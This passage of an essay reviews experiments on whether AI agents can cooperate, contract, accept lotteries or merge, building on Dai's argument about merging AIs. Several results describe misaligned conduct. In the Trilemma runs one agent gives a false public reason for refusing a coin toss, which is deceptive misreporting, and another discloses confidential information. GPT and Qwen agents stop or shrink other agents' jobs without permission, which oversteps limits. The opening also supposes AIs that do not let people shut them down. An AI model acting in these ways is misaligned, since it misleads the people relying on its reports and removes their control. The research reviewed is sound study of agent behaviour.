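Human control could be another obstacle. In the post that started the discussion, Dai noted that an AI that lets people shut down or change it and its successors might not be able to merge with one that doesn't, because the two would have to agree on whether people could shut down the AI they built together.

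### What current agents can do

No experiment found so far has had AI agents build a successor, permanently give up their resources, or draw lots to decide whose goals would survive, but several have tested other parts of the process.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can predict what a program will do by reading its code. The models read 239 programs for playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and predicted which would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models were worse at predicting programs that made random choices, which would matter to agents checking a lottery.

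Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write programs that could read their opponents' code. Agents told to deceive sometimes wrote programs meant to mislead an opponent, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner assumed that each agent saw its opponent's actual code, and they didn't use formal proofs. The programs were far simpler than the neural networks that wrote them, and an agent planning a merger would need to understand the network.

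Binding contracts can help current agents cooperate. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a board of red and blue squares, often needing each other's chips for some of their moves. When they could only make promises, they failed to keep 32 percent of them on average, ranging from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for a small Qwen model. Some of these failures may have happened because an agent had run out of chips. The researchers then let the agents negotiate contracts before moving. On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both finished 61 percent of the time without a contract and 79 percent of the time when the game carried out the contract automatically. With contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted during the game, both finished only 46 percent of the time.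 The agents seemed to rely too much on these contracts and made fewer of the extra trades they needed.

On other boards, one agent could finish alone and the other needed help. Automatic contracts raised the weaker agent's average score by 68 percent but made no significant difference to the stronger agent's. If shares follow power, as Tomasik argues they will, we would expect the stronger agent to demand more. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have missed profitable terms and settled for balanced ones. Agents that bargain better might be less generous.

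*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to encourage cooperation among six models. In games played only once, the more recent models almost always refused to cooperate. Contracts that let agents pay each other for cooperating achieved about 80 percent of the possible gain from full cooperation. Mediators achieved about 70 percent, and playing the same partner repeatedly achieved 59 percent.

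The mediator is the nearest thing in these tests to a jointly built successor. The agents proposed rules for a third party that would act for them, voted on the proposals, and then decided individually whether to let it choose their moves. They could all read its rules in advance. But the agents gave up control for only one game, and the experiment guaranteed that the mediator would follow its rules, whereas merging agents would have to provide that guarantee themselves.

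Current agents are less willing to accept a random draw. In *Trilemma* (2026), some agents had to keep their users from being paired with a certain colleague while protecting confidential information. In 11 of 80 runs, an agent mentioned a coin toss or drawing lots, but the agents held a toss in only two. More often they refused, because a toss meant a 50 percent chance of the pairing they had to avoid. One agent rejected a toss as a "do-over of a closed call", but its private reasoning gave the forbidden pairing as the real reason. In another run, an agent revealed the problem with the colleague because it expected the toss to do more harm. As Tomasik's argument predicts, these agents rejected a lottery when they preferred their fallback.

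Randomness works better when the agents don't mind who gets what. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) studied groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they divided their requests well. Groups of a model called Sol completed an average of 6 jobs when the agents received no number, 7.25 when each received a different number, and 5.12 when all nine received the same one. Different numbers gave otherwise identical agents a way to make different choices. Agents have to accept much more in a merger by lottery, because the loser's own goals are defeated.

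*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what agents might gain by merging. It compared a single agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The users' requests competed for a shared resource but left room for compromise. The table shows the results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could send each other messages.

| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
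|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code to a project: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

The clinic figures cover cases in which information about a patient arrived over several calls. In a fourth setting, where agents arranged shared meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams.

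Conflict explains only part of the gap. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other agents' computing jobs without permission, but the groups in which this happened usually scored higher. Many other agents did nothing. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the shared meals and trips, agents often placed an order before reading a message about what another user wanted. A single agent avoids such problems because it receives all the requests.

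The experiment therefore supports Dai's view that one agent can avoid the overhead of coordination, but not that separate agents would choose to become one, because the researchers decided which users would share an agent and no agent had to give up its own goal. Paliskara and colleagues also found that teams could sometimes catch up without merging. When every agent had clearer instructions, the clinic teams outperformed the single agent for both Claude models, by 95 to 84 percent for Opus 5. Adding a leader with instructions to put the most valuable work first had the same effect in computing teams of four and eight. If agents can get most of the benefit of a merger from better rules, they have less reason to risk everything they own on a lottery.
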